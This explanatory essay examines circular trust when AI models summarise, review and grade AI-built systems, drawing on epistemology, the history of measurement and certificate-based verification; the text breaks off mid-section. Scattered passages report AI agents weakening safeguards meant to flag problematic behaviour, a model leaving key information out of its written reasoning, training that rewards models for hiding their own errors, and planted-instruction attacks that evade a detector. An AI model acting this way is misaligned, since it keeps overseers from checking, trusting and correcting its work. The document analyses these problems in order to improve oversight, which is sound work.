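# Using AI to explain and check AI-built systems: the problem of circular trust

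## What is circular about using AI to explain and check AI-built systems?

AI developers now use AI models to write software, prove theorems and build further AI models, often faster than people can read the results. They also use them to summarise, explain and review that work. Circular trust is the problem that arises when nobody can check either the work or the tool that assessed it. Trust in the work then depends on trust in the tool, which itself needs to be justified. The problem is older than AI. Philosophers have long asked how anyone could show that a source of knowledge is reliable without relying on it, and computer scientists have asked how to verify the programs that verify other programs.

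### A change to the training code

Suppose a company is about to train a new model. An engineer asks the company's current model to add a filter that keeps test questions out of the training data, since a model trained on the questions will score well regardless of its ability. The current model (the writer) writes two thousand lines of code. Another model (the summariser) condenses them into one sentence, "The filter removes all test questions from the training data." A third model (the reviewer) reads the code and returns "approved, no defects found". The engineer reads the summary and the verdict but none of the code, and starts the training run.

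If the filter removes only questions that match word for word, reworded copies will stay in the training data. The new model will then score higher on its tests than it should, and the company will overestimate what the model can do.

The engineer's confidence depended first on the summary, which had to describe the code that would actually run and include anything that would have changed the engineer's mind. It left out such a detail, but was close enough to the truth that a reader had no reason to question it.

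A reviewer's approval is evidence that code is sound only to the extent that the reviewer is more likely to reject bad code than good code. Suppose one change in ten has a serious flaw, and a reviewer rejects 80% of flawed changes and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it approves 20 flawed ones and 855 sound ones, so its approval lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 2.3%. A reviewer that rejects 5% of all changes regardless of quality approves 95 flawed ones and 855 sound ones, so the chance remains 10%. Both reviewers approve most changes, so an engineer can't tell from a single approval which kind of reviewer gave it.

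The engineer also needs grounds for believing the 80% figure. A track record might provide them, but a person or a model had to decide which past changes were flawed, and if it was a model, the engineer needs grounds for believing that model too. The engineer is also assuming that the three models don't share the misreading that led the writer to match word for word. Finally, the engineer relies on the software that gave each model its files, the computers it ran on, and nobody having altered the code between review and training.

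Current practice is close to this. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes to the company's code before they merge. Claude wrote most of that code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. With that catch rate and the other numbers as above, an approval would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 7%. This probably understates the reviewer's value, since those bugs had already slipped past skilled engineers and were presumably harder to spot than most. A considerable strength of the test is that the incidents are known to have happened without relying on a model's opinion.

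### The terms

An *AI-built system* is a model, program, proof or research result produced mainly by AI that no person has fully understood. This excludes a program that an AI wrote and a programmer then read and understood line by line, because it raises no special difficulty.

A *checker*, or verifier, is anything that accepts or rejects a claim about a system. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) lists individual mathematicians, the mathematical community, proof-checking programs and hypothetical superintelligent machines as possible verifiers.

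The engineer never wrote a *specification*, an exact statement of what the system is supposed to achieve. The instruction "Keep test questions out" doesn't settle whether a reworded question still counts as a test question, and a reviewer that read it narrowly was right about everything it checked. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned of bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it."

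The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a check to be valid but that the check does not test. In the example, it includes the reviewer, the software connecting the components, and the engineer's loose wording. It also includes the summariser if the engineer relies on the summary to know what the reviewer approved.

A *certificate* is extra data, supplied with a result, that lets a simple procedure confirm the result without trusting whoever produced it. For example, a sceptic may reasonably doubt an AI's report that 8,051 is not a prime number. If the AI adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the sceptic can do the multiplication and no longer has to rely on the AI's honesty or competence. The trusted base is then only the arithmetic. The engineer had a sentence and a verdict, but no certificate to check them with.

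### Circle, regress and relocation

People use "circular" for several different troubles, which need different remedies.

In a *circle*, the support for a checker leads back to that same checker. A model that vouches for itself is the smallest case, and two models that vouch for each other make a slightly larger one. Yampolskiy notes that a self-verifying checker could contain an error that causes it to certify itself wrongly. A pass is therefore what one would expect from a good checker and from some bad ones. (A failure is more interesting, since a checker that finds itself faulty has given a reason for doubt either way.)

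Some of Anthropic's published figures are nearly circular, because a Claude model judges whether sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, succeeded. They would be fully circular if Anthropic's only reason to trust the judge were the success rates it produced. In a related experiment, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a human researcher had chosen a wrong next step, and had various Claude models suggest one based on the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the company's best model that April, above the human's choice 64% of the time. A judge that simply favoured machine-written suggestions would have given much the same result, so the staff repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's choice had been strong. There the judge rated the models'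 suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. This makes blanket favouritism unlikely, but the judge and the models it assessed could still share subtler biases.

A *regress* is a chain of checks that continues without end instead of circling back to its start. The engineer could ask a fourth model to audit the reviewer and a fifth to audit the fourth. Yampolskiy cites the mathematician Cristian Calude and colleagues, who observed that eventually "one runs out of agents who could check the proof", and that all of them could have erred. Yampolskiy concludes that checking can raise the probability of correctness but never guarantee it, and adds that the chain typically ends in a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify either. The lack of a guarantee is a minor problem by itself, because people also rely on bridges and medicines without one. It becomes serious if the extra checkers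 add no confidence, or if nobody is justified in relying on the last of them. Philosophers have proposed several ways such a chain might properly end.

*Relocation* takes only one step, in which doubt about one system becomes equal doubt about another. If the engineer doesn't know whether the writer can build a data filter, and has no better idea whether the reviewer would notice a bad one, then the reviewer's approval leaves the engineer with as much doubt as before, but about the reviewer instead of the writer.

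Whether shifting trust to another party gains anything depends on what is known about that party. For example, the research organisation METR got extensive access to Anthropic to assess how much AI is speeding up research there, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a reader who accepts METR's conclusion is relying on its judgement of material the reader cannot see. That may still be a gain, since METR is a separate organisation and disclosed where the redactions mattered. The engineer's reviewer might be a gain too, but the engineer would need to know something about it beyond its verdicts.

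### Explaining and checking

The summariser and the reviewer did different jobs. The summariser gave an explanation, which a person has to understand, while the reviewer gave a verdict, which a person only has to accept.

An explanation fails when it leaves the person with a false picture, which can feel exactly like understanding. It can also fail by being accurate but too long to follow, or by leaving out the one thing that mattered. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on automated safety research, reports that Anthropic found its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had left key information out of its written reasoning, even though it had used that information to reach its outputs. A check fails when it passes bad work, rejects good work, or measures the work against the wrong specification, and the person then doesn't learn why.

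An explanation can sometimes catch errors that a review misses, and vice versa. If the summary had stated that the filter removes exact matches, the engineer might well have objected, even without any expertise in the code. The word "approved" gives no one anything specific to object to. But a reviewer can go through two thousand lines of code, which no one-sentence explanation could convey. The explanation and the review are not always independent, though. If the reviewer had worked from the summary instead of the code, a single mistake in the summary would have made both unreliable.

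The same model can also do a task badly and still check it well. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 have spotted glaring problems in its work that it had failed to flag but identified at once when asked directly.

Researchers already use AI checks that come without explanations in ordinary research. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, disclosed in a note to a post on the mathematics of research speed-ups that "the math was checked by Claude but not a second human". Readers have to decide for themselves how much to trust Claude's check.

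### How much of AI research AI now does

According to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. This pushes engineers towards reading summaries.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far coding agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) speed up the company's work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing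 the code that runs and serves finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise could reflect better delegation, since its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where computing power goes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably caused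 most of the acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

Several of these numbers depend on AI graders. The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic's 26% rests partly on ratings that Claude generated. An earlier report in OpenAI's series, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases, to decide whether agents had succeeded. OpenAI limited that analysis to tasks with a discoverable true outcome and dropped the uncertain ones. This makes the grades more credible, but it also removes the cases where a grader would have the most trouble. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention.

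AI agents can edit the software used to check AI systems. According to an OpenAI incident report of 20 October, mentioned by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Some plans for restraint depend on such checks working. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each laboratory commit to capability limits and not cross any of them until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. If AI tools supply most of that ability, somebody has to decide whether the tools' own reports can show that the milestone has been met. Alignment bootstrapping, the plan of having each generation of AI help make the next one safe and assess it, has the same problem.

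The practice is also spreading outside the laboratories. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes British executives who use one AI to fact-check another's output. In the survey behind the article, 56% of business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The figure does not show how many of those insights had passed a check by a second AI, so it is better evidence of the need for checking than of how well this method works.

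### Two opposed intuitions

The common objection that AI checking AI proves nothing is too strong, because some answers, such as the factors of 8,051, can be verified no matter who found them. The objection has more force when work arrives without a certificate that can be checked in this way. Models learn from similar data by similar methods, so a checker may overlook the very mistakes that the writer tends to make. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work", because admitting a fault reduces reward. Transformer also raises the concern that blind spots will compound from one generation of models to the next, until models told to check work carefully habitually make it look carefully checked instead. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that AI systems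 capable enough to help much with safety would also be in a position to do great harm, so a good deal of safety has to come first.

The opposite intuition is that checking work is easier than producing it, so a checker can be less capable than the maker. Editors, for example, improve novels they could not have written. Anthropic's reviewer would have caught bugs that its engineers had missed, and Opus 4.5 could find faults, when asked, in work it had just done badly. In a related argument about safety, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people, but considers it "much easier" to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it.

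The training filter example supports both sides. The engineer could have planted ten reworded test questions in the data and checked whether the filter removed them. This would have exposed the flaw in a few minutes, without reading any code or relying on what the three models reported. But the engineer would first have had to think of testing reworded questions, and the summary and the verdict both suggested that there was nothing left to look for.

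Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many of the important claims can be tested the way the ten planted questions test a filter. The claim that a filter catches reworded questions can be. But there is no agreed test so far for whether a model will do honest safety research when nobody is watching. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for this, and of no consensus on what would be good enough. Greenblatt expects that developers may hand this research over to AI anyway, because if progress speeds up "you don't have better options". A lack of better options is a reason to use AI checkers, but it isn't evidence that they are reliable.

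## Can a chain of checkers end in something that needs no further checker?

Ancient Greek sceptics posed the problem of the last checker in terms of reasons. Suppose someone gives a reason for a belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. Either the reasons never run out, or one of them repeats, or the person stops at a claim they give no reason for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these three undesirable outcomes Agrippa's trilemma. The sceptic concludes that nobody has a good reason to believe anything.

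The engineer with the training filter can avoid both an endless series of reviewers and a circle of them only by trusting the last reviewer without giving a reason.

### Three replies to the trilemma

Foundationalists hold that a chain of justification can end in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as reports of one's own sensations or, for Descartes, "I exist". In a chain of checkers, a foundation would be a check that deserves trust without a further audit. Multiplying 83 by 97 comes close. Yampolskiy uses the term "axiomatically correct verifier" for a less comfortable case, a verifier whose correctness people accept without justification. An engineer who leaves a reviewer model unchecked because time has run out is treating it as one of these.

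Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another. The simplest version allows a circle of reasons, which critics reject as begging the question. In the more common version, a belief gains support from being part of a body of beliefs that fit together. For a checker, that body might include its reviews, test results, incident records and users' complaints. Agreement among these sources is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. If one model wrote the reviews, the tests and the incident summaries, they might agree even if the system didn't work.

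Infinitists, a small minority, accept an endless series of reasons. Klein's *Infinitism* states the worry that if every reason needs another, giving one seems to gain nothing. Aristotle objected that finite minds can't grasp infinitely many reasons. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* explains, infinitists grant that every chain anyone recites ends. They claim only that no reason is immune to legitimate challenge, and that a reason can strengthen a belief before anyone has defended the reason itself.

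Infinitists also ask foundationalists what makes a stopping point good. If they answer that it is reliable, then evidence of its reliability would strengthen the conclusion, so another reason could still be added. Foundationalists have replies to this objection, but it fits the engineer's case well, because an engineer with evidence that the last checker is good is better off than one whose last checker merely happens to be good.

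Of the three views, infinitism is the most practical guide to checking machines. It requires every checker to stay open to audit, but it doesn't require infinitely many audits. To keep a checker open to audit, its logs must be preserved and someone competent must be available to reopen the question, though for many AI-built systems such a person is hard to find.

### A gauge that certifies itself

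The obvious evidence about a checker is its track record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined what happens when that record comes from the source being tested. Suppose someone tries to show that sense perception is reliable by collecting many perceptual beliefs, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the window, and finds that 97% were true. They checked the beliefs by looking, or by looking at a photograph or an instrument reading. Their argument is epistemically circular, because nobody could accept its premises without already relying on perception. It isn't logically circular, since "Perception is reliable" is not one of those premises.

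The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes an example from Jonathan Vogel (2000) that makes such reasoning look absurd. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge, which is highly reliable, though she has no evidence that it is. Each time she looks at it, she forms the beliefs that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever having checked the tank. Vogel calls this bootstrapping.

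A company would be doing the same if it let a reviewer model approve a hundred changes, recorded each as "approved, and sound" because the reviewer had approved it, and then reported that the reviewer had a perfect record. Probably no company would do this openly, but it could happen by accident if a second model judged which changes were sound and was itself a copy of the reviewer with different instructions.

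Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects many theories of knowledge. If a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable, they can use that knowledge to establish its reliability, which seems too easy. Requiring them to know first that the source is reliable also creates a problem, which Cohen (2010) describes for perception in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. Trusting one's eyes seems to require a prior reason to think them reliable, but finding such a reason seems to require using them.

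Externalists accept the easy knowledge because they think a belief from a reliable source can be knowledge even if the believer can't show that the source is reliable. On this view, Roxanne knows how much fuel she has because her gauge is reliable. Alston defended a similar position. He argued that if seeing a tree justifies nothing without a justified belief that sight is reliable, then the two together should need a further belief about their combined reliability, and so on. At some point a source has to give justification without being defended first, and an epistemically circular argument can then justify its conclusion. Alston accepted that people can defend any particular belief, but not also every premise that the defence relies on.

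This may be a good defence of ordinary knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone choose a checker. In a 1993 book quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston wrote that such an argument offers "a stone instead of bread", since one can also say that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is. The engineer wants to tell good reviewers from bad ones before relying on either, and "If this reviewer is reliable, its approvals give you knowledge" doesn't help with that because it is equally true of both.

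A reviewer model is also easier to check independently than eyesight. Alston called a source "basic" if every good argument for its reliability has to draw on the source itself. Perception is probably basic, so people have to live with the circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Crispin Wright's view that people are entitled to accept some starting points without evidence, because otherwise they could not justify believing anything. An engineer doesn't need that entitlement to trust a reviewer model, because an engineer who distrusts the model can still run the code, plant bugs in it to see whether the model finds them, or ask a colleague. These checks avoid the circle as long as other AI tools don't supply all the remaining evidence.

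### What a pass is worth when the checker is in doubt

Doubt about a checker reduces the value of its verdict without destroying it. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being flawed. A reliable checker passes 95% of good systems and 10% of flawed ones, while an unreliable one passes everything. If the user is certain that the checker is reliable, the chance of a flaw after a pass is

(0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

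If the user is only 70% sure, a flawed system passes with probability 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, and a good one with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.965. The chance of a flaw after a pass is then

(0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.965) ≈ 8.7%.

A pass from a doubtful checker still more than halves the risk, even if the user hasn't first found a final checker that is beyond question. An audit that raised confidence in the checker from 70% to 90% would lower the remaining risk to about 4.7%. More auditing could never lower it below 2.6%, because even the reliable checker misses some flaws. At some point another audit isn't worth doing, which is a practical reason to end the chain.

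A system's own assurance is weaker evidence than any of this. If sound and unsound systems give the same assurance equally often, hearing it leaves the chance of a flaw at 20%. Thomas Reid made the same point about people in the eighteenth century, arguing that you can't learn whether a man is honest by asking him.

We can use the same arithmetic to see what is wrong with Roxanne's method. The reliable checker passes 78% of all systems, good and flawed together, and the unreliable one passes 100%. Each pass is therefore slight evidence that the checker is unreliable, but a user who reasoned like Roxanne would grow more confident in it each time. One pass should lower the user's confidence that the checker is reliable from 70% to about 65%, and ten passes in a row on unrelated systems should lower it to about 16%.

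A system with a known flaw is a much better test. If the checker rejects it, the user can rule out that the checker passes everything. If the checker passes it, confidence drops from 70% to about 19%. (Real checkers can be unreliable in other ways, such as rejecting at random or missing one particular kind of flaw, so a real test would need many planted flaws of different kinds.)

### How a novice chooses between experts

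People already depend on experts whose work they can't assess. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone, and argues that deferring to others is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues propose that AI agents should have to demonstrate competence, state their conclusions in a form that others could prove wrong, and be honest about the limits of what they know.

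In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. Some of them suit AI checkers much better than others.

A novice can judge experts partly by their arguments. The novice can't follow the technical steps but may notice that one expert always has an answer to the other's objections. In a person, this is some sign of knowledge. But a language model can produce a fluent answer for either side in seconds, so its fluency indicates very little. An argument is more useful if it points to something the novice can look up or try.

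Goldman also considers agreement among other experts, which adds support only if they didn't all get their opinion from the same source. A guru's thousand followers add no support for the guru's opinion if they would have believed whatever the guru said. Models trained on much the same data may be more like those followers than like independent experts.

Novices can also look to third-party appraisals, such as degrees and licences for people, or benchmark scores and reports by outside evaluators such as METR for AI models. Marchal and colleagues want agreed thresholds of competence in each field before wide deployment. But unless novices know more about the evaluators, relying on them only moves the doubt from the AI to the evaluators. Appraisals of AI products can also go out of date overnight, because a company can replace the model behind a product name, whereas a degree stays with the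 person who earned it.

A novice can also look for a reviewer's interests and biases. An AI reviewer owns no shares in the company, but its training may have rewarded it for giving approvals that pleased people or, as Greenblatt warned, for staying silent about its own mistakes. Outsiders can read a human expert's declaration of interests more easily than they can learn how a company trained its AI reviewer.

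Goldman puts most hope in track records. A novice can't follow the calculations an astronomer uses to predict an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. AI checkers are well suited to this test, because testers can give a model thousands of planted flaws and reset it after each one, which they couldn't do with a human reviewer. Anthropic produced this kind of evidence when it compared its code reviewer with past incidents. But a track record only covers questions whose answers eventually become visible.

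### How thermometers improved without a trusted standard

Thermometers are the most encouraging precedent, because their makers started without a trusted standard. Hasok Chang describes the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To know that mercury expands evenly as it warms, one must measure its temperature, which already requires a thermometer.

People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. They accepted the first instruments because the readings mostly agreed with those sensations, and then used the instruments to correct the sensations. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives the same reading either way. A numerical scale also needed fixed points. The temperature of boiling water was less steady than investigators had hoped, because water can heat past its normal boiling point before it boils. The temperature of the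 steam above it was steadier.

Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air still disagreed between the fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault applied a test that didn't require knowing the true temperature: two thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed when they were made from different kinds of glass, but air thermometers agreed well even when Regnault varied the density of the air, so he preferred them.

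Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on a standard that later stages may correct. It resembles coherentism, and it could have failed as Roxanne's check of her gauge did, since thermometers that agree can all be wrong in the same way. It didn't, because investigators repeatedly tested the instruments against things that behaved independently of them. Ice melted and water boiled regardless of what any thermometer read. Gases, liquids and metals each responded to heat in their own way, so investigators had many chances to discover that a scale didn't fit.

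In some areas, events can show that an AI checker is wrong. Programs crash, and predictions turn out false. A team can start with people's rough judgement of code, find where a reviewer model disagrees, run the code to see who was right, and correct whichever was wrong. Running the code matters most when the reviewer is wrong in a consistent way. Goldman has pointed out that contradictions would expose randomly unreliable eyesight. Systematically unreliable eyesight might not produce contradictions, and neither might a systematically unreliable reviewer.

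A thermometer can be checked against melting ice, which stays at the same temperature whatever the thermometer reads. Nobody has yet found a similar reference point for a model's honesty. The evidence comes largely from tests that people and models design and grade, and developers can train a model until it does well on them.

### Kernels, definitions and conventional standards

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes that a chain of AI checkers can properly end in a definition, in a conventional standard like those of measurement science, or in the kernel of a formal system, which applies fixed rules mechanically. Yin argues that a chain should never end in another language model, because that model's errors are likely to resemble those of the model under test.

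Yin's clearest example is a mathematics problem with two answers, 0 and 2, for which an AI system gave only 2. A checker substituted 2 into the problem and passed the answer. It could not detect the missing 0 because it tested only the answer it was given. Yin then restated the task as finding the complete set of solutions, and a program that computed this set rejected the answer. The chain can end there for anyone who accepts the problem and trusts the program.

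The proposal fits some of Yin's other examples less well. One chain ended in the case data for a set of fictional patients, and another in a sample of a model's normal responses, which a program used to detect manipulated behaviour. Both are data rather than kernels, definitions or conventions, and someone can reasonably ask whether they are accurate or typical. The detector also missed 40% of attacks in which the model followed a planted instruction without showing it in its output. Even the equation solver in the first example is a large, ordinary program, and such programs have bugs.

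A convention also settles less than people usually want to know. Since 2019, long after the work that Chang describes, scientists have defined the kelvin by a fixed value of a physical constant. That definition settles what a kelvin is, but not whether a particular thermometer is accurate. Similarly, if a committee declared that a model counts as honest when it scores 95% on a certain test, the chain would end, but nobody would know more about whether the model was honest.

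Yin concedes part of this. A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that a language model wrote the right statement, which Yin treats as a question "one level up". Yin also holds that for open-ended factual questions, such as medical diagnosis, a checker can test an answer against evidence but can't guarantee that it missed nothing.

The ban on ending a chain with a language model may be too strict in practice. Yin tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, in which one language model screens the inputs and outputs of another from the same family. The input screen blocked all 30 runs of each of two kinds of attack, and the output screen blocked none. Yin gives both screens the lowest grade because nothing independent supports their verdicts. The grade fairly describes what the screens guarantee, but someone choosing between them would learn more from the number of attacks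 each one blocked.

Yin's grading scheme needs a checker too. When separate AI raters applied it to about 50 checking methods, they agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.77 to 0.84 on kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, but they scored only about 0.43 to 0.55 for agreement with Yin. Yin says agreement between language models shows only that the procedure is repeatable, and that independent human raters have not yet applied the scheme.

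## Which results can be checked without trusting whoever produced them?

A certificate, such as the factors of 8,051, avoids circular trust because we can check it without assuming anything about its maker, which may have been skilled, lucky or trying to deceive. This means that even an unreliable maker can be useful. As Cook argues in *Automation and Validation*, an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to anyone who can identify the other 10%.

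However, a certificate covers only one result. Checking the AI's factors of 8,051 gives us no reason to believe its next answer, and a maker's motives can still affect which certified results it shares.

### From factors to solver logs

A number's factors prove that it isn't prime, and there are also certificates that prove a number is prime. For 7, the maker can supply the number 3. Dividing 3, 3², 3³ and so on by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which are all the possible remainders except zero. Mathematicians have proved that this can happen only if the divisor is prime. For a large number n, the checker tests only a few powers, but needs the prime factors of n − 1 to choose them. Those factors need certificates too, but each factor is smaller than the number before it, so the series soon reaches 2 and stops.

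Many problems in planning and chip design reduce to whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logic formula. One such formula is "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)". If a solver reports that x = true, y = false, z = true satisfies it, anyone can check the three parts one by one. Checking a formula with a million parts takes longer but requires no more skill.

A claim that an answer is the best possible needs more, because the checker must rule out every alternative. Suppose a bakery earns £3 on each tray of bread (x) and £2 on each tray of cakes (y). Its oven holds four trays, so x + y ≤ 4, and it has flour for three trays of bread, so x ≤ 3. An AI recommends three trays of bread and one of cakes, which earns £11. To prove that no plan earns more, it supplies the multipliers 2 and 1. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives

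2(x + y) + x ≤ 8 + 3, or 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The left side is the bakery's income, so no plan can earn more than £11. Mathematicians call the multipliers a dual solution. If a problem with linear limits, a linear goal and quantities that can be fractions has a best answer, it also has multipliers that prove that answer is the best.

Proving that a formula has no solution can be much harder. Consider the four requirements "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The first two force x to be true, and the last two force it to be false, so no solution exists. A solver can log its reasoning as a series of such steps, and a short program can check that each one follows from earlier lines. But the log may have to rule out an enormous number of cases.

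In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to study whether the whole numbers up to some limit can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and it is its own certificate, taking less than a kilobyte. The proof that none exists up to 7,825 took about 200 terabytes. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that for some formulas with no solution, every proof that uses only a basic step called resolution must be exponentially long. Other kinds of step shorten some of these proofs, but nobody knows a method that gives short proofs for every formula that has no solution.

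### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied certificates to software from untrusted sources. A cryptographic signature can show who produced a program, but Necula objected that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. In Necula's scheme, the user publishes a safety policy stating exactly what a program may do. The producer compiles the program and marks certain points in it, such as the start of each loop, with facts that always hold there. A fixed procedure turns the program and these facts into a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the statement and sends the proof with the program.

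The user's computer works out the statement to be proved again from the code it received and checks the proof against it, so a proof about some other program won't pass. If someone alters the code on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. The user has to trust only the policy and the fairly simple software that does the checking.

Necula's main example was a function that adds the numbers in a list. The policy required it to read only permitted memory and to return an integer. A function that always returned zero would also have passed.

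For years the main obstacle to formal verification was the work of writing proofs, which AI has now greatly reduced. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody needs to read them all if the program that checks them is sound.

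These proofs share the main limit of Necula's example. They establish only that programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that they apply to 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A library with such a proof can still return wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults of this kind, where software breaks unwritten rules for how it should work. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

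Proving facts about compiled code removes one large item from the trusted base. The user no longer has to assume that the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, is free of bugs (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

A checker can sometimes use a randomized test of the answer instead of a certificate. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test for checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers.

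Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an AI returns a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the last entry is wrong. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final vector with C times r. If C is correct, the two vectors always match.

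With r = (0, 1):

- Br = (6, 8)
- A(Br) = (1×6 + 2×8, 3×6 + 4×8) = (22, 50)
- Cr = (22, 51)

The second entries differ, so C is certainly wrong. With r = (1, 0):

- Br = (5, 7)
- A(Br) = (1×5 + 2×7, 3×5 + 4×7) = (19, 43)
- Cr = (19, 43)

These match because (1, 0) picks out only the first column of C and the error is in the second. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

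For matrices of any size, at least half of the vectors expose a wrong answer. If C has a wrong entry in some column, we can group the vectors into pairs that differ only in the position for that column. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr by the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both vectors in a pair, so at least one exposes the error.

A wrong answer therefore passes one random test with probability at most 1/2, and k independent tests with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. For 20 tests, that is less than one in a million. This bound holds for every wrong answer, including one designed to be hard to spot, as long as its designer doesn't know in advance which vectors the tests will use.

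The test takes fewer steps than redoing the multiplication because multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a vector takes about n² steps, while the schoolbook method for multiplying two such matrices takes about n³. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, one test takes about 3 million steps and 20 tests take about 60 million, while redoing the multiplication takes about a billion.

Faster multiplication methods exist, but they can't close the gap between multiplying and checking. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes two results by OpenAI. In October 2026 the company found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps for large n. In November it proved that no method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can do fundamentally better. Checking therefore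 provably takes fewer steps than multiplying with any such method. Nobody has proved the same for methods that work on the bits of the numbers.

### Questioning a prover of unlimited power

In an interactive proof, the checker asks the maker (the prover) a series of questions, each chosen partly at random. This short exchange can replace an enormous certificate.

Suppose a prover claims to know how many of the four combinations of true and false satisfy "x or y". The right answer is 3. The checker first writes true as 1 and false as 0, then rewrites the formula as x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The number of solutions is the sum of this expression over the four combinations. The expression also has a value for inputs such as x = 5, which mean nothing in logic, and the checker can use such inputs to test the prover's claim.

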